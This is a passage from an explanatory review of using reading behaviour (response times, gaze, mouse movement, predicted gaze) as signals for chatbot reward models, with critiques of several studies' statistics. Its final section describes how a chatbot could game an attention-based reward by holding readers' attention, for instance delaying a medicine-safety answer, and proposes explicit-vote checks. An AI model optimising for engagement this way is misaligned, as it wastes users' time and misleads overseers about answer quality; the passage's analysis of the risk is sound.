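Careless votes are a more serious problem because they are also fast. If a rater clicks at random after two seconds, each of these methods may treat the click as a strong preference. Comparing votes by the same rater does not help if that rater is careful on some items and careless on others. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* notes that online workers' attention varies and suggests using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. A record of the text each rater uncovered with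 the cursor could serve the same purpose, since a two-second vote with almost no text uncovered deserves less weight.

So far, none of these methods has improved a reward model for chatbot responses using real response times. PreferRead raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly, which fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Response times are still worth logging, but using them to weight votes is premature until a project has shown that they predict something else, such as whether a second rater will agree.

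### Gaze as an extra input

A reward model can also take behavioural data directly as input. Using GREAT, the eye-tracking dataset of students reading pairs of short texts, He and colleagues trained a small network to predict which text each student preferred. Its inputs were a Llama model's numerical summary of each text, a measure of how predictable the wording was, and up to three measures of that student's gaze. They trained only the small network and left the Llama model unchanged, because 487 pairs are far too few to train a large one.

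Without gaze data, the network predicted 60.1% of preferences correctly. Adding time per pixel and total fixation time raised this to 63.9% (p = 0.046). When backward eye movements were also added, accuracy was 63.7% (p = 0.039).

These figures cover only strong preferences, which make up about 30% of the dataset, or roughly 146 pairs. The best improvement therefore amounts to five or six more correct predictions. He and colleagues tried four combinations of gaze measures, and a standard correction for four tests would raise the smallest p-value to about 0.16. Gains on weaker preferences and ties were even smaller. The result is consistent with gaze carrying some information about preference, but it is too weak to justify buying eye trackers for this purpose.

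The network also requires gaze data from the person whose preference it predicts, so it cannot use gaze to score a text that nobody has read. It can still help predict what a student thought of a text they have just read.

### Predicting missing votes from the mouse

Most users read responses and never rate them, so a chatbot company might want to predict what users thought after reading. Chang and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with the 695 pairs in IFLLM, their dataset of webcam gaze and mouse movements.

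The text of the responses alone was little help in predicting the workers' votes. Several text-only reward models predicted about 55% of votes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, asked directly which response was better, matched 53% and 55% of votes. The responses came from capable models, and the workers had chosen topics they did not know well, so they would have missed many errors. In such cases, votes depend heavily on personal taste, which a model cannot infer from two good answers.

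Chang and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs were the lengths of the texts, how long each worker spent on each response, how far they read, and where their gaze and cursor were at different times. It predicted 60.7% of votes correctly with all these features and 64.2% with the 50 most useful ones.

The lower figure is more trustworthy. The researchers measured accuracy by cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with each of the other parts as the test set. But they chose the 50 features using all the data, including the votes they later used for testing, so a feature that happened to match those votes by chance was more likely to be chosen. To avoid this, they would have had to choose the features again in each round, using only the four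 training parts.

Even the 60.7% figure could slightly overstate how well the forest would predict ordinary users' preferences. Workers answered the preference question below the responses while the recording continued. The researchers tried to identify and exclude the time spent answering from some features, but other features covered the whole recording. If a worker's cursor crossed the preferred response on the way to an answer button, the forest could have learned from that movement, which users who never vote would not make.

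Mouse data contributed more to accuracy than gaze data. With the selected features, accuracy was 62.7% without gaze data and 60.9% without mouse data. Gaze was more useful for short responses, and the mouse for long ones that workers had to scroll through.

Behaviour was much worse at predicting absolute ratings. When workers scored a single response from 1 to 5, the features explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. The workers rarely changed their score within a session. Records of behaviour may therefore help show which of two responses someone preferred, but not whether either was good.

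### Training chatbots on predicted votes

Chang and colleagues next used the predicted votes to train eight small language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the responses in IFLLM, then applied a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's responses to 300 new prompts, before and after DPO, on a scale from 1 to 10.

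| Source of the votes for DPO | Accuracy in predicting workers' votes | Average score gain |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' actual votes | – | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without the mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The gain from mouse data was nearly three times the gain from text alone. Longer responses do not explain the gain from mouse data, because the average response length of the models trained on it fell from 229 before DPO to 203 after, by the paper's measure.

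Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but the trained models worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that the forest overfitted to noise in the webcam data. More surprisingly, training on predicted votes produced better models than training on the workers' actual votes. The workers' votes had no confidence levels, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the mouse data with the effect of weighting votes by confidence. Weighting the workers' votes by the forest's confidence would separate the two effects.

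The average is also uncertain because results varied across the eight models. Mouse data gave a larger gain than text for six of them and a smaller one for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B. Treating each model as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference. The result is promising, but a repeat with different models could produce a much smaller gain.

A check with human judges covered 30 prompts and used only Llama 3.2 3B. Two workers rated each response after searching the internet for factual errors. Training on mouse and gaze data raised the overall rating by 0.38, which was statistically significant. The paper gives two figures for the change from text-only training, −0.41 and −0.05, and the larger drop appears to come from a different question. On the same prompts, the automatic judge's ratings rose by 0.47 for both versions. The check provides some support for using behavioural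 data, but it did not include the mouse-only version, which had the best result in the main test.

### Synthetic gaze

A reward model that takes real reading behaviour as input is hard to use in RLHF, because training keeps producing new responses that people would have to read. If each of 100,000 responses took 30 seconds to read, collecting gaze or mouse data from one reader per response would take 833 hours. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs new behavioural data in each round of RLHF. Using DPO on a fixed set of responses avoids collecting more data within a round, but the set becomes less relevant as the chatbot changes.

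In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) generate gaze data instead of recording it. Their system, GazeReward, passes the prompt and response through a model that predicts eye movements. They tried two such models, which produce between one and five measures for each token (a word or part of a word). The measures include the length of the first fixation, total reading time and the proportion of readers who would look at the word.

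A small network converts these measures into vectors of the same size as the reward model's token vectors. GazeReward then combines them with the text in one of two ways. GazeConcat places the gaze vectors before the text, with special markers around them. GazeAdd adds each gaze vector to the vector for the matching token. Because the two models can split words differently, GazeAdd first realigns the gaze measures with the reward model's tokens. The reward model then learns from chosen and rejected responses in the usual way.

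Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that GazeReward improved accuracy by over 10% on several human preference datasets. If other teams can reproduce gains this large, GazeReward would be much easier to adopt than real eye tracking, because it needs no cameras and can score any new response.

Synthetic gaze is predicted from the text alone, so it contains no information about the person who voted. Two raters who disagreed about a response would have identical synthetic gaze, even if one of them had skipped the last paragraph. Any benefit must come from helping the reward model learn useful properties of the text, such as which words are difficult or likely to attract attention. Shuffling the gaze measures between words would show how much of the gain depends on this information and how much comes from the extra network.

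The OASST-ETC results also suggest that synthetic gaze misses part of how raters read. Reading times predicted from the text alone differed less clearly between chosen and rejected responses than the raters' own reading times did.

### When a model learns to hold attention

Using attention as a reward creates a different risk. IFLLM workers tended to read more of the responses they preferred, so a reward model trained on their records will tend to score responses higher when they keep people reading. A chatbot trained on those scores can then raise them by writing better answers or by holding attention in other ways.

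Suppose someone asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. One response says "No" in the first line and briefly explains why. Another opens with a story about a man who made this mistake and doesn't reveal what happened to him until the last paragraph. The second response will probably get more reading time and scrolling, although the first is more useful. Confusing writing could also score well on reading time, because it slows readers down.

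Attention may predict preference in the original data but stop predicting it during training. The IFLLM responses came from models that nobody had trained to maximise mouse movement, so a response that kept people reading was often one they liked. After training, the chatbot may produce many responses that hold attention for other reasons. A reward model that learned only from the old responses would still score these new responses highly.

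Chang and colleagues found no obvious signs of this after one round of training. The responses became shorter, and in the small human check they seemed more relevant but slightly less informative. The risk should grow if a company repeats the process. The researchers propose such a cycle, in which better responses attract more users, whose behaviour then trains the next model. They also warn that it could reduce the variety of language models and encourage companies to track people without consent.

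The most direct safeguard is to keep asking some users for explicit votes after every round. If the predicted votes increasingly favour the new model but the explicit votes do not, the chatbot has probably learned to influence users' behaviour rather than to give better answers. Votes cast immediately after reading can also fail to reveal this problem, because people may enjoy a response that wastes their time. For questions with a practical goal, the project should also check whether users found what they needed and how long it took. In the medicine example, a user who reads one line and leaves may be the most satisfied.
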